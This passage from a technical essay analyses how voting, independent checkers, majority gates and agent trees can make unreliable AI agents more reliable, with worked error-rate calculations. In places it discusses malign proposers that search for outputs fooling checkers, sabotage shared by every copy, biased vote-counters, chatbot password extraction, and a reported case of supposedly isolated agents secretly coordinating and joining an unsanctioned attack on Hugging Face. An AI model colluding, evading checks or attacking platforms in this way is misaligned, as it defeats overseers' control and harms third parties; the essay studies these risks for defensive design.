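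The puzzle also removes the main difficulty in Christiano's scheme, which is that an agent must recognize a good proposal it didn't make. Each move has one right answer, so correct calls give identical replies and the recognition failure q does not apply. Ordinary code compares the replies and counts the votes, which avoids the errors a model could make in counting. Checkers Jumping shares these features.

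A smaller experiment by Meyerson and colleagues goes somewhat beyond them. They had GPT-4.1 mini multiply large numbers without prescribing a method. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and others voted on the proposals. Several splits may be good, so the voters had to judge proposals instead of repeating their own answers. Increasing the number of votes needed to win raised the success rate to 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit pairs. This is closer to Christiano's setting, although the final product still has only one correct value.

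In Mehta's question-answering experiments, the agents chose their own path and confidently settled on a wrong answer in 5.5–10% of tasks. MAKER's rule would not help in these cases, since it stops as soon as the first k replies agree.

The errors in these experiments were accidental. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that very small steps could also make malign behaviour less dangerous, because each agent sees little of the task and independent agents have less opportunity to collude. This seems right for harm that requires a long plan or a view of the whole task. But if something in the current position triggers the same sabotage in every copy, the sabotage wins the vote three to none, and the filter accepts it as long as the replies are short and correctly formatted.

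## Checkers who approve or reject a single proposal

Each voter in MAKER has to produce the right move itself, so voting fails on any step that the model usually gets wrong. But it is often easier to recognize a good answer than to find one. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, a 2026 workshop paper by Watts and Sokol, describes a scheme based on this difference. One call writes a proposal, and n calls to a checker each approve or reject it. If at least k approve, the system returns the proposal. Otherwise it draws a new one and the checkers vote again. Unlike the three agents in Christiano's scheme, the checkers propose nothing and don't talk to each other.

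### A proposer that is usually wrong

Suppose the proposer is wrong 60% of the time, and each checker independently approves 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. If a proposal needs at least four approvals from five checkers, a good one passes with probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵, or 91.9%, and a bad one with probability 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵, or 3.1%.

Out of 1,000 proposals, about 367 good ones and 18.5 bad ones pass, so 4.8% of the accepted answers are wrong. The system needs an average of 2.6 proposals per accepted answer, and each proposal takes six calls, so an accepted answer takes about 15.5 calls. A majority vote among three such proposers would be wrong about 65% of the time if the wrong proposers all gave the same answer, and adding proposers would increase that error rate.

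To see why the threshold moves, let G be the chance that a good proposal gets at least k approvals and W the chance that a bad one does. If the proposer's failure probability is ε, the share of accepted answers that are bad is

εW / (εW + (1 − ε)G)

The checkers multiply the odds that a proposal is bad, ε/(1 − ε), by W/G, which is an improvement whenever W is less than G. If the checks are independent, this holds whenever a checker approves good proposals more often than bad ones. The condition doesn't depend on ε, so checking helps with any proposer that is sometimes right. A majority vote lacks the checkers' second source of information, so the proposer's own error rate determines which answer wins.

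A worse proposer still needs more checkers and many more draws:

| Checkers (n) | Approvals needed (k) | Proposer wrong 60%: accepted answers wrong | Calls per answer | Proposer wrong 99%: accepted answers wrong | Calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 3.7 | 97% | 6.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.8% | 15.5 | 77% | 151 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.68% | 26 | 31% | 729 |
| 15 | 11 | 0.10% | 40 | 6.3% | 1,518 |

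Watts and Sokol suggest running the checkers one after another and stopping when the result is certain. With five checkers, two rejections are enough to reject a proposal, and most bad proposals get them quickly. In the worked example, this reduces the number of calls from 15.5 to about 11.4 but takes longer.

### Choosing the number of checkers

To choose n and k, a developer collects a sample of proposals, labels each one good or bad, and runs many checks on each. The developer uses the results to estimate ε, the two approval rates, and how much compute a check takes relative to a proposal. A program then tries pairs of n and k, discards any pair that another beats on both compute and failure rate, and picks the remaining pair that meets the target failure rate with the least compute.

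Watts and Sokol tested this kind of checker on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's second reply was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. Checkers running on the same model approved 73% of the right replies and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted replies were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked reply. In the second task, a customer tried to trick a GPT-3.5 chatbot into revealing a password, which had worked in 11 of 50 trials. Of 1,000 accepted replies, 32 revealed some information.

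The paper states that both runs required four approvals out of six, but its predictions fit a threshold of three. For the maths task, the formula gives 3.7% wrong answers with k = 4 and 15.5% with k = 3, and the paper's prediction is 15.5%. Its prediction for the password task also matches k = 3. The runs therefore probably accepted any proposal with at least three approvals. In an earlier version, Watts and Sokol (2024) counted rejections instead. Redrawing after four rejections out of six is equivalent to requiring three approvals, which may explain the mix-up.

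The password run also shows that the checks were not independent. Of the proposer's 168 bad replies, 32 (19%) passed. At the measured approval rate, independent checks would have let through about 8%.

### When failures can become arbitrarily rare

Adding checkers drives failures towards zero only under the stricter condition that the most approved of all possible outputs is safe. Suppose checkers approve this output 95% of the time and no bad output more than 80% of the time. If the system requires approval from 90% of the n checkers, the safe output almost surely passes when n is large, while the chance that any bad one passes shrinks exponentially with n. The computation per answer grows in proportion to n, so each further tenfold reduction in failures requires about the same number of extra checkers.

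The condition applies to each output individually, so a low average approval rate for bad outputs isn't enough. Suppose 2% of bad proposals in the worked example fool every checker and the others fool fewer than before, so the average stays at 30%. With five checkers, the share of wrong answers rises from 4.8% to 6.9%. With fifteen, it rises from 0.10% to 3.0%, and no number of checkers can bring it below 2.9%. Han (2026) calls this a selection effect in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, because the errors that pass the first checks are the ones most likely to pass the next.

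This makes the boldest projections in the workshop paper hard to believe. The paper projects one failure in a trillion for the maths task, at about 109 times the cost of an unchecked reply, based on the individual approval rates in its sample. But the sample contained only 62 wrong replies. If 2% of wrong replies fooled every checker, a sample that size would contain none of them 29% of the time, and the true failure rate could not fall below about 3%. Watts and Sokol accept that nobody can guarantee the condition when the number of possible outputs is enormous, and advise confirming low failure rates by experiment.

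### Checkers with the proposer's blind spots

A model that checks its own work may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Judging their own answers in a fresh conversation, the models approved 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. The researchers then had every model judge wrong answers from all six. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of approval were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the checker had made the error itself.

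If the 30% approval rate in the worked example applied to errors by other models, and the odds of a checker approving its own errors were 2.3 times as high, it would approve 50% of them, and 23% of accepted answers would be wrong. If the odds were 8.5 times as high, it would approve 79% of its own errors, and 54% of accepted answers would be wrong, so five checkers would barely improve on the proposer. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the question again doesn't fix the problem, because in 79.0% of cases the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it.

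Checkers based on other models are a partial remedy. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A third of the wrong answers received approval from at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had been independent, with the same average approval rate of 50.7%, the share would have been about 15%.

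Iyengar also shows that extra votes lower the share of accepted answers that are right exactly when they raise the approval rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Going from one vote to a majority of nine did this on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, and overall accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered the approval rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right ones by 7%. With 64 proposals per question, it improved accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. The value of more checkers thus depends on the task, and a developer has to measure it with errors made by the actual proposer.

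### Proposals that win approval

Approval rates can also change with the proposer. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that checkers notice the surface errors weak models make, such as self-contradictions. Strong models carry an early mistake through a consistent argument, and checkers approve the result more often. Fixed software tests have the same weakness. In Iyengar's data, 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an old and small model, passed a set of standard tests, compared with 31% of wrong programs by GPT-4o. In a training loop that keeps improving the proposer, a developer would have to remeasure the approval rates every round.

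A malign proposer might search for proposals that get past the checkers. The relevant figure is then how often checkers approve the most convincing bad proposal it can find, not the average bad proposal. If each checker approves that proposal 70% of the time, 46% of accepted answers in the worked example are wrong. If the approval rate is above 90%, the checkers increase the error rate.

Some checkers are very easy to fool. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such weaknesses, reports that short phrases with no content led Llama-3-70B to approve wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) aims to limit the chance of accepting each false claim, rather than the average over claims, which is the right kind of guarantee for this case. It also includes tests in which one model is told to defend a wrong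 answer.

Redrawing also creates a weakness if training has made the proposer malign. The formula assumes that each new proposal is independently good or bad, but a malign proposer makes only malign proposals, and the system redraws until the checkers approve one. With unlimited redraws, a proposer that is malign with probability ε produces bad accepted answers with probability ε, the same as without checkers.

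A limit on redraws would help. In the worked example, a bad proposal passes once in 32 attempts, so a system that stops after three draws would accept something from a malign proposer 9% of the time. It would almost always accept something from a good proposer. A long run of rejections is therefore a warning, and a developer should look into it instead of letting the system continue.

### Good proposals that look bad

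Rejecting good proposals often does no harm beyond requiring extra draws. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one reward model (a model trained to score answers) approved only 2.0% of wrong maths answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If the same proposer is wrong 60% of the time, a single check by this model would leave 4.7% of accepted answers wrong. That is about as good as the five checkers in the example, with half as many calls.

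Checking can make accepted answers worse when the good answers to a particular question are hard to recognize. Suppose checkers approve 20% of the good proposals and 30% of the bad ones. With five checkers and k = 4, 87% of accepted answers are wrong, compared with 60% without any checking, and each accepted answer takes about 280 calls. So W must be less than G on each question, much as a majority vote needs a small ε on each input. Han shows that averages can mislead here too. In his example, checkers approve 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. Yet as the system requires more unanimous approvals, it eventually accepts almost only wrong answers, because some wrong answers nearly always pass and few right ones do.

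*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports tests with gpt-oss-120b in which checkers were allowed to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. On problems from the Putnam competition, a vote of sixteen judgements caught 38.4% of the invalid proofs. If 60% of proposed proofs were invalid, about 49% of the accepted proofs would still be invalid. A checker with a more structured procedure and its own training did better, catching 89.6%, which would lower that figure to about 14%. Both methods had trouble with the hardest proofs, and the trained checker caught only 62.3% on a set built from recent research problems.

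### Auditing the steps where agents disagree

A checker can compare several lines of reasoning at the points where they diverge, instead of judging whole proposals. Yang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), using groups of three agents running on models with three to eight billion parameters. Their system splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges similar steps into a tree. Wherever the tree forks, an auditor model sees the shared reasoning up to that point and the next few steps of each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch. The researchers trained the auditor on forks where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one.

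The auditor replaced the final vote in four existing multi-agent systems. Averaged over these systems and four sets of maths and general knowledge questions, accuracy rose by about 3.2 percentage points. In a system where the agents first debate, the results were:

| Questions | Majority vote | One judge reads all the reasoning | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 83.5% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
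| Competition maths (AMC) | 19.3% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 54.9% | 55.2% | 57.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.6% | 67.0% | 69.7% |

The gain over majority voting comes from questions that the majority gets wrong but one agent gets right. On GSM8K, the auditor recovered 65% of these, while a judge that read the full reasoning recovered only 7%. The auditor also overturned 2.7% of correct majorities. At these rates, auditing beats voting unless correct majorities are more than 24 times as common as the recoverable questions. Stronger agents leave less to recover, and with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gain on GSM8K after a debate was only 0.4 points.

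Part of the auditor's advantage over a majority vote comes from training. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the vote was right 29.8% of the time, an untrained auditor 32.3% and the trained one 34.2%. On TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, the figures were 59.9%, 60.9% and 63.4%. Comparing the forks helps even without training, but training accounted for almost half of the gain on MuSiQue and most of it on TriviaQA.

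The auditor can only choose among answers the agents have already given. When the vote failed, none of the three agents had the right answer in 83% of cases on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA. A system that can reject all the proposals and draw new ones might answer some of these correctly, if its checkers can recognize a right answer.

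## Voting when the counting of votes can fail too

An auditor that chooses between lines of reasoning can choose wrongly, and so can any AI that decides which answer has won a vote. Most of the formulas above omit these errors. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a reliable machine when every part sometimes fails, including the parts that count the votes.

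### A gate that sometimes gives the wrong result

Von Neumann's basic part is a *majority gate*. It receives three yes-or-no signals that should all be the same and passes on the value that at least two of them have. Suppose each signal is independently wrong with probability ε, and the gate itself fails with probability η, in which case it passes on the opposite of the majority. (Von Neumann uses the two letters the other way round.) The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Together:

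η + (1 − 2η)(3ε² − 2ε³)

With ε and η both at 1%, this comes to 1.03%, so the vote is slightly worse than a single signal. The vote is also worse at any other failure probability below one half if the gate fails as often as its inputs.

A worse signal can still gain from such a gate, and it may gain more if the outputs go on to further gates. To see how far this can go, it helps to work with the *bias* of a signal, u = 1 − 2ε, which is how much more often the signal is right than wrong. A perfect signal has a bias of 1 and a coin toss has a bias of 0. An ideal majority of three turns u into (3u − u³)/2, and the gate's own failures multiply the result by 1 − 2η. One round of voting therefore takes u to

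(1 − 2η)(3u − u³)/2

When u is small, u³ is negligible, and the round multiplies the bias by about 1.5(1 − 2η), which exceeds 1 only if η is below 1/6. The multiplier is smaller when u is larger, so if η is 1/6 or more, the bias shrinks toward zero with every round.

When the gate failure rate η is below 1/6, repeated rounds bring the bias u to a stable value given by u² = (1 − 6η)/(1 − 2η). For η = 1%, this corresponds to an error of 1.03%. A signal that starts out wrong 30% of the time has errors of 22%, 13%, 5.7%, 1.9% and 1.1% after the first five rounds, but further rounds can't bring the error below 1.03%. If gates fail 20% of the time, which is above 1/6, a signal that starts out wrong only 1% of the time is wrong 20% of the time after one round and 42% after ten.

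The error never reaches zero because the last gate can always fail, and no later vote corrects it. When η is small, the error settles at about η + 3η². The first term is the chance that the last gate fails, and the second is the chance that two of its three inputs were wrong.

### Computing is harder than cleaning up a signal

The limit of 1/6 applies to a signal that already exists in three copies. A gate used for computation receives three different signals, and an error in any of them may make its output wrong. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) therefore distinguishes a denoising threshold from a computation threshold.

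Von Neumann's first construction takes a majority vote among three copies of every signal before each computation step. His proof that errors stay under control requires gates that fail less than 0.73% of the time, or at most 0.41% for a final error of 2%. He noted that further rounds of triplication would raise the 0.73% limit, but not beyond 1/6. The network roughly triples in size with every step, so a twenty-step computation needs about 3.5 billion times as many gates. Von Neumann called the procedure impractical.

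Von Neumann avoided relying on a single final gate by never reducing a result to one signal. Each signal travels on a bundle of N lines, and the machine reads the bundle as a yes if, say, at least 80% of the lines carry a yes, and as a no if at most 20% do. The gates that compute degrade the bundles, since wrong lines from two input bundles can add up in the output. The machine then shuffles the lines to separate those with a common origin, and majority gates that each take three lines restore the bundle. If the gates are reliable enough, increasing N can make the failure of a whole bundle as rare as the designer wants.

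For AI agents, the equivalent would be to have many agents count the votes separately, so that no single agent settles the outcome. But a reliable reader still has to count the final bundle.

### Gates with more inputs

A gate with more inputs raises the bias of a weak signal by a larger factor, so it can fail more often before the signal is lost. For a majority of k signals, with k odd, the factor is

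f′(0) = k · C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2) / 2ᵏ⁻¹

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items out of n. It is 1.5 for three inputs and 1.875 for five. The condition (1 − 2η)f′(0) > 1 then gives the threshold:

| Inputs per gate | Gain on a weak signal, f′(0) | The gate must fail less than |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1/6, or 16.7% |
| 5 | 1.875 | 7/30, or 23.3% |
| 7 | 2.19 | 19/70, or 27.1% |
| 15 | 3.14 | 34.1% |

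Among formulas, which are networks where each output goes to only one further gate, no arrangement of gates with an odd number of inputs has a higher failure threshold than repeated voting. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) finds the exact failure probability below which such formulas can reliably compute any yes-or-no function, and it matches the threshold in the table. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) credits the result for three inputs to Hajek and Weller and adds the threshold for two inputs, (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. At or above that level, a formula can only compute functions that depend on a limited number of inputs, however large the formula is. Whether the same threshold holds for networks that reuse outputs was still a conjecture.

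Adding inputs to each gate barely lowers the error floor. At η = 1%, the error at which the system settles only falls from 1.03% with three inputs to 1.001% with five, because the last gate still fails 1% of the time.

### Code that counts and models that judge

A program that compares strings and adds up votes fails so rarely that η is practically zero, so the earlier formulas hold unchanged. MAKER counts votes this way, and code could also count the approvals in Christiano's scheme. A model has to decide the outcome when long answers say the same thing in different words, or when the decision requires weighing arguments against each other.

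How much counting errors matter depends on the task. Spotting the most common of three short answers is much easier than producing one, so η is probably far below ε. Weighing three long arguments may be as hard as answering the question, in which case the vote achieves nothing. Counting also has to be more reliable when individual failures are rare. In Christiano's example, three copies of him who each go bad on one day in a million could in theory form a group that fails on one day in 330 billion. If another copy with the same flaw decided the outcome, the group would still go bad on about one day in a million.

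It matters whether the fallible step comes before or after the count. Suppose a model reads each reply and notes which answer it supports, and code then counts the notes. A misreading now corrupts one vote, and the other votes can correct it. The threshold for repeated votes of three is still 1/6, because for a weak signal the order of the two steps makes no difference. But the error settles much lower:

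| Failure probability of the fallible step | Error settles at, if it comes after the count | Error settles at, if it comes before the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1003% | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 1.03% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| 15% | 31% | 23% |

A developer who needs a model to interpret free-form answers should therefore have it interpret each answer in a separate call, and leave the final decision to code.

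Trees of questions leave even less room for a fallible counter. In a tree where each copy asks its own b subquestions, adding counting failures to the equation for the voted answer gives x = 3(ε + bx)² + η. This has a stable solution only if

ε ≤ 1/(12b) − bη

With ten subquestions, the limit on ε was 0.83% when the count was perfect. A counter that fails once in 2,000 votes lowers it to 0.33%. If the counter fails as often as the calls, both must fail less than about 0.076% of the time. In a tree with shared sub-answers, counting failures add up over the nodes, so a tree of 11,111 questions needs a counter that fails less than about once in a million votes to keep its contribution under 1%.

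All of this assumes symmetric failures, where a failing gate turns yes into no as readily as no into yes. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) notes this assumption in von Neumann's analysis. A malign counter, though, would have no reason to overturn a majority that was already bad. If a failing counter always picks the bad answer, a vote of three is bad with probability η + (1 − η)(3ε² − 2ε³), and repeated voting can hold the error down only if η is at most 1/9. Above that, the error rises towards 100%, whereas symmetric failures would push it towards 50%, where the votes carry no information.

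### Messages and shared errors

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) applies similar mathematics to groups of AI agents. In its main model, many agents at the bottom of a tree answer the same yes-or-no question. Each agent above them takes the majority of b votes and passes the result up. All branches do the same task, unlike those in a tree of subquestions.

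The tree is needed only because agents can read a limited amount of text. If an agent can read 100,000 tokens and each message is 1,000 tokens long, it can take in at most 100 votes. A tree with five votes per node and six levels lets 15,625 agents take part, and no agent has to read more than 5,000 tokens. Without this limit, one agent reading everything would always do at least as well as a tree, since the tree's nodes only pass on summaries of what that agent would read in full. For example, 243 independent agents that are each right 52.5% of the time reach 78% accuracy with a single majority vote, but only 68% with five levels of three-way votes.

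Two quantities determine whether such a tree works. The first is *message fidelity*, γ, which is 1 minus twice the chance that the receiving agent misreads a vote, so γ is 0.9 if it misreads 5% of them. The paper suggests measuring γ by writing known answers into messages of a given length and counting how often an agent misreads them. (In the bounds by Zhao and colleagues, γ meant the lead of the right answer.) The second is the shared-error correlation, ρ, which here is the chance that a single draw decides all the votes at a node.

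Each level changes the bias in two steps. The message multiplies it by γ. The majority then leaves it unchanged if all votes are the same, and otherwise raises it as a majority gate would, by a factor of f′(0) for a weak signal. The gain per level is therefore

α = γ[ρ + (1 − ρ)f′(0)]

Liu and colleagues prove that the bias of a deep tree falls to zero if α is 1 or less. If α is greater than 1, the bias settles at a positive level that doesn't depend on how accurate the agents are, as long as they are better than chance. The proof relies on the shape of the majority curve, which flattens as the bias grows. The gain is therefore greatest for the smallest biases, and if those shrink, all larger ones shrink too.

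Shared errors lower the share of votes that agents may misread:

| Shared-error correlation (ρ) | Three votes per node | Five votes per node | Fifteen votes per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 23.3% | 34.1% |
| 0.2 | 14.3% | 20.6% | 31.6% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 15.2% | 25.9% |
| 0.8 | 4.5% | 7.4% | 15.0% |

With three votes per node and ρ = 0.5, the tree fails unless agents misread fewer than 10% of the messages. Agents can easily pass on a yes or a no without error, but they misunderstand longer messages more often. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* estimates that about one brief in sixteen between agents goes off target, though it measures instructions sent down a tree, not votes sent up. If agents misread votes at the same rate, a tree with three votes per node would fail once ρ exceeded about 0.7.

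### Above the threshold and still worse off

A gain above 1 means only that the tree makes weak agents better, while reliability amplification requires it to make good agents better. Suppose agents misread 5% of the messages and ρ is 0.5. With three votes per node, α is 1.125, which is above the threshold, but the error settles at 8.6%. Such a tree greatly improves agents that are wrong 30% of the time, but it makes agents that are wrong 2% of the time more than four times as error-prone.

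Even very good messages may not be enough to improve a model that is already reliable. If agents misread 1% of the votes and errors are independent, a deep tree brings the error down to 0.03%. With ρ = 0.5, the error settles at 1.1%, so a model that fails 1% of the time would do better on its own. The level at which errors settle is therefore more useful than α to a developer who starts with a fairly reliable model.

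Passing an answer along a chain of agents is worse still if they add no new evidence. Each handoff multiplies the bias by γ, so at a misreading rate of 5%, an answer that starts out certainly right is wrong 33% of the time after ten handoffs. Liu and colleagues conclude that a chain helps only if its agents check the answer or add to it.

### Many weak agents or one strong agent

A group of agents should also do better than a single agent given the group's whole budget. Liu and colleagues compare the two by how fast the bias grows with computation.

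For a single agent, they assume that the bias is proportional to xᵝ, where x is the computation it uses on the task. The *single-agent exponent*, β, is something a developer has to measure for each model and type of task. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the computation doubles the bias. For a tree, each level multiplies the number of agents by b and the bias by α, so the bias grows in proportion to Nˢ, where N is the number of agents at the bottom and

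s = log α / log b

They call s the *organization exponent*. As the budget grows, many weak agents can outpace one strong agent only if s is greater than β. The formula gives these values of s:

| Conditions | Three votes per node | Five votes per node |
|---|---|---|
| No misread votes, independent errors | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 5% of votes misread, independent errors | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| No misread votes, ρ = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
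| 5% of votes misread, ρ = 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The 243 agents that are each right 52.5% of the time reach 68% accuracy in a tree with three votes per node. If β is 0.2, one agent with 243 times the computation has three times the bias and is right 57.5% of the time, which is less accurate than the tree. If β is 0.4, it has nine times the bias and is right 72.5% of the time, which is more accurate than the tree.

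This comparison leaves messages out of the budget. The paper counts each message twice, once for writing it and once for reading it, which adds three message lengths per agent when b is 3. Counting messages shifts the best design towards fewer and stronger agents, especially when s is only slightly above β. At β = 0.2 with perfect messages, each agent should think for about 3.5 message lengths if errors are independent, and about 190 if ρ = 0.5. The budget at which the tree overtakes the single agent rises from about 14 message lengths to about 530. Both budgets cover only two or three agents, where the assumption of a smoothly growing tree is rough, so the direction matters more than the numbers. With a larger budget, longer messages are also worthwhile if they are easier to read correctly, because a higher s helps more when there are more agents.

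No tree of majority votes has an s above 1/2, however many votes each node takes. So if β is 1/2 or more, splitting the budget can't give faster growth. A single agent can easily reach β = 1/2 by answering the question many times and letting code count the answers, because the bias of a large majority vote grows with the square root of the number of independent votes, as long as the signal is weak. Liu and colleagues include such repeated sampling among the ways an agent can use its computation. Code can read any number of votes, so there is then no reason to use a tree. The case for a tree is therefore strongest where only another agent can read the votes and longer thinking helps little.

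The condition has limited bearing on the main problem of reliability amplification because it describes agents that are barely better than chance, before the bias settles. A developer who wants to reduce failures from 1% to 0.03% starts with a bias of 0.98, where the power laws for the agent and the tree no longer hold.

### What the simulations tested

Liu and colleagues checked the threshold by simulation. They used five votes per node, a misreading rate of 20% and agents that were right 52.5% of the time, and varied ρ from 0 to 0.8. For these values, the formula gives a threshold of ρ = 0.24. The predicted bias agreed closely with estimates from 50,000 random runs for trees of ten and thirty levels, and the change from growth to collapse was sharper in the deeper trees.

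The simulations drew votes from the random process that the theory assumes, not from language models, so they confirm the mathematics but can't show whether real agents behave this way. As evidence from real agents, the paper cites another group's equal-budget experiments, whose results it describes as broadly consistent with its predictions.

The trees were also far larger than anyone could run. Ten levels with five votes per node have almost ten million agents at the bottom, and thirty levels have about 10²¹. The threshold has a smaller effect at practical sizes. With ρ = 0.5, well into the region of collapse, each level keeps 86% of the bias, so three levels with 125 agents lower the accuracy from 52.5% to 51.6%. With independent errors, even ten levels raise it only to about 58%.

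### A blind spot common to every copy

The model draws shared errors independently at each node. Three agents at one node may all make the same mistake, but this doesn't affect the agents at other nodes. If no messages are misread, the error therefore falls to zero in a deep tree for any ρ below 1, even 0.9. This seems much too optimistic for copies of one AI model, which have the same blind spots throughout the tree.

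Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time, ρ is 0.2 and agents never misread a vote. In a single vote among all the agents, the error can't fall below ρε, or 2%. In the model's tree it can:

| Agents | One vote among all agents | Tree with three votes per node, shared errors drawn at each node |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 27 | 2.0% | 0.29% |
| 81 | 2.0% | 0.06% |

Yet a tree can't get more information from a set of votes than someone who sees all of them. The two columns differ because the tree's agents share errors only with their neighbours, while the agents in the other column share them with everyone. If a fifth of the draws were common to the whole tree, its error would also stop falling at 2%, however many votes or levels were added.

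The same thing happens in another version of the model, where agents estimate a number and each node averages the estimates. A single average over all agents leaves a share ρ of the original squared error, however many agents take part. A tree with perfect messages has no such lower limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ρ may vary with depth and that the model is a rough guide to which constraint matters most. The omission makes trees look better than they are, and increasingly so with every level.

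Measuring ρ as the paper proposes would not show whether errors coincide for a local reason or because every copy of the model shares a blind spot. The method compares pairs of agents whose votes are combined at the same node, and their errors coincide equally often in either case. A developer could also compare agents from distant branches. If their errors coincide about as often as those of neighbours, every copy shares the blind spot, and different models or an outside check will help more than further votes.

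Copies can also come to share errors while they work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of some 1,200 then joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Shivam reports this in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, drawing on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). A value of ρ measured on agents that work alone may therefore be too low for agents that talk before they vote, as they do in Christiano's scheme.

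## Measured costs of splitting work among agents

So far, the capability cost of voting, Δ, and the gain from splitting a task into parts have both been assumed numbers. For example, Δ might be twenty minutes of discussion in every hour. Christiano's experiments didn't measure either number. Researchers have since measured how much information agents lose when they pass work to each other, and how teams compare with a single agent on a similar budget.

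### Findings lost at each level

The agent at the top of a tree can only use what the agents below pass up. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, a single-author preprint from September 2026, Rong He counts how many separate facts, or *findings*, reach the top. The model assumes that an agent which receives b items keeps each one with probability

C · b^(−d)

Here C is the chance that the agent keeps an item that arrives alone, and d determines how fast retention falls as the agent attends to more items at once.

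A single agent that reads all N findings keeps C · N^(1−d) of them. With two levels that each handle √N items at a time, each level keeps a fraction C · N^(−d/2) of its findings, so C² · N^(1−d) reach the top. This is the single-agent result multiplied by another factor of C. Since C can't exceed 1, splitting never increases the number of surviving findings in this model. The result would change if agents kept nearly everything on lists up to some length, because splitting the work into lists of that length would then lose almost nothing.

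Rong He estimated d at 0.34 from 600 records of AI agents researching questions on the web. An agent that found four times as many sources used only about 2.3 times as many. The preprint estimates C from 16,082 cases in which a search returned results and the agent then wrote its next turn. A result counts as kept if that turn contains the result's address or the distinctive words of its title. In the 550 cases where the search returned only one result, the agent kept it 57.1% of the time.

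The 57.1% doesn't come from agents summarizing their work for other agents. Rong He acknowledges that it also counts useless search results as lost when the agent was right to ignore them. A sub-answer that an agent asked for will probably be more relevant to it than a typical search result, so sub-answers should be lost less often.

Each extra level also requires instructions to the agents below. Rong He estimated how often agents misunderstand these instructions, using 1,012 records of multi-agent runs that other researchers had labelled for coordination failures. Runs with more handoffs had more such failures, and the increase implies that agents understand 93.9% of their instructions. Most of the evidence for the increase comes from one software framework. The true figure may be higher, because a run that goes wrong tends to produce extra handoffs.

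Together, the two estimates imply that each extra level keeps 0.571 × 0.939, or 53.6%, of the findings. A tree with four levels would deliver 15% as many findings as a single agent that reads everything. A tree with six levels, about as many as a million calls allow without votes, would deliver 4.4%. These figures don't directly measure how often answers are correct, because losing an irrelevant finding does no harm but losing a single necessary fact can make an answer wrong.

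### Keeping errors away from the top

Rong He sees the main benefit of splitting in the protection of the top-level agent. Lower agents finish their work and disappear, along with any errors in the text they have read. The top-level agent keeps everything it reads until the end. With 100 findings and a 2% chance that any item it reads is wrong, the model gives:

| Levels | Findings that reach the top | Items the top agent reads | Chance that none of them is wrong |
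|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 100 | 13% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 10 | 82% |
| 3 | 3.4 | about 5 | 91% |

The preprint ranks trees by the number of surviving findings multiplied by the chance of an error-free top level. Two levels score highest here, at 5.2, compared with 1.6 for one level and 3.1 for three. The best number of levels grows very slowly with the number of findings, to three for 10,000 findings and five for 100 million.

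This ranking assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If one wrong finding is enough to spoil a summary, each summary is wrong 18% of the time. All ten are then right 13% of the time, the same as for a single agent that reads everything, so the second level doesn't improve reliability and still loses almost half of the findings. The benefit therefore depends on lower agents catching errors before they report, which the preprint doesn't measure. Voting at the lower level might catch these errors.

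The model also treats any error at the top as a complete failure, which Rong He considers too harsh for a long text where most errors do little damage.

Splitting can save money on large tasks, because an agent working alone must keep rereading a growing text. Rong He calculates that, at equal spending, two levels of agents deliver more findings than one agent once a task involves more than 403 findings. In records of real use, coding agents read a median of 22 tool results per session with Claude Code and 40 with Codex, so most tasks were far too small for splitting to save money this way.

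### Which tasks a team does better

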